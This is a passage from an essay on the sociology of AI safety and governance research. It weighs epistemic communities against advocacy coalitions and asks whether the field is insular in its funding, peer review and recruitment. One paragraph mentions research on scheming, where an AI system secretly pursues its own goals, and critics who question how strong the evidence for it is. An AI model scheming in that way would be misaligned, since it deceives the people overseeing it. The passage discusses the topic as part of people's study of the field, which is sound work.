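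AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that could make unity harder. Researchers still disagree about what future AI systems will be able to do, whereas nuclear strategists understood the basic effects of the weapons they argued about. Private companies build AI, while governments built and owned nuclear weapons. A temporary aim that supporters of law and supporters of a halt could both back, such as being able to verify what data centres are doing, might play the role that arms control played for the disarmers. Work on verification has attracted people with quite different final aims, which is some evidence that this could work.

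### Advocacy coalitions

Political scientists also group people in a policy dispute into advocacy coalitions, an idea Paul Sabatier developed in the 1980s. He grouped people by what they want from policy and whether they work together to get it. A coalition can include officials, campaigners, journalists and researchers. Its members share what Sabatier called policy core beliefs, such as how serious a problem is and whether governments or markets should deal with it. They will compromise on details, such as the wording of a rule, long before they give up these beliefs. Members don't need expertise, though it is useful to the coalition.

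This describes the dispute over halting AI development better than Haas's concept does. The three speakers at Bernie Sanders's Senate briefing in September 2026 had no training in common, but at least Hinton and Sanders both wanted AI development to slow down. A coalition that wants the United States to win the AI race would likewise include officials, company executives and think tank researchers.

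The history of compute thresholds also fits Sabatier's prediction that coalitions will change details before core beliefs. As the weaknesses of compute as a measure became clear, supporters of the thresholds proposed adding revenue, capability tests and yearly reviews, but still believed that the most capable models need special rules. An epistemic community might have done the same, however, because the evidence undermined only the measure, not the reason for regulating.

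In other respects the coalition idea fits less well. Sabatier expected coalitions to last a decade or more, and AI policy is too young to test this. Support for chip controls unites people who want to defeat China with people who want time to make AI safe, and the two groups could split as soon as a treaty became possible. Sabatier's concept is also little help in understanding what people believe about cause and effect, where much of the interesting disagreement lies. It explains why an alignment researcher and a lawyer might sign the same letter, but not why so many of them reason about AI races in the same way.

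Advocacy coalitions therefore better explain disagreements over policy, while a shared epistemic community better explains the vocabulary and arguments that many people on different sides use. Neither idea implies that governance researchers are a separate group, since each coalition also recruits technical researchers.

### Is the field insular?

People on different sides of a dispute may reason alike because the reasoning is good or because they all learned it from each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues for the second explanation, mainly about technical researchers. Safety researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often work, live and socialise together. A small group of donors funds much of the research and the training programmes that lead to it. Coefficient Giving alone has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups that work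 on transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, so the criticism comes from within the network being criticised.

Much of the research also skips ordinary peer review. David Krueger, who supervised Alan Chan's doctorate, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI.

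The drawback is that mistakes may survive. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Other critics compare studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists hoped to find language in apes and read too much into what the animals did. These critics point out that a small, tight-knit group of researchers, most of them already worried about advanced AI, wrote most of the papers on scheming. The critics take the risk of scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

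Governance researchers are open to some of the same charges. GovAI depends largely on three donors, its board overlaps with other centres in the field, and in 2019 many governance drafts circulated only in private. But CSET and RAND have other sources of money and hire people from the military and the civil service, so governance is probably less closed than alignment. This openness is one reason governance researchers agree less. Cross's work implies that a united group persuades governments more easily, but that an insular one may lose the credibility it needs to be heard. A field can't easily be united without being suspected of some insularity.

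One reply to the charge of insularity is that universities are taking up the subject. Krueger recalls that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says that universities have no shortage of students for it. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, but this is weaker evidence because MATS belongs to the network that critics call insular, and it can attract more applicants without becoming more open. Safety papers that convince reviewers with no ties to the field would be better evidence.

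For years, governance researchers have published some of their work in computer science venues. Belfield presented the study of AI activism at a conference run by two of the main professional bodies in computing, and Zhang and colleagues published their survey in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. But most governance researchers make claims about law, history or the behaviour of states, and the people best placed to find mistakes in those claims work in law schools and departments of history and politics. A historian of arms control who reviewed a think tank's proposal for an AI treaty might know of a failed precedent that no one at the think tank had heard of.
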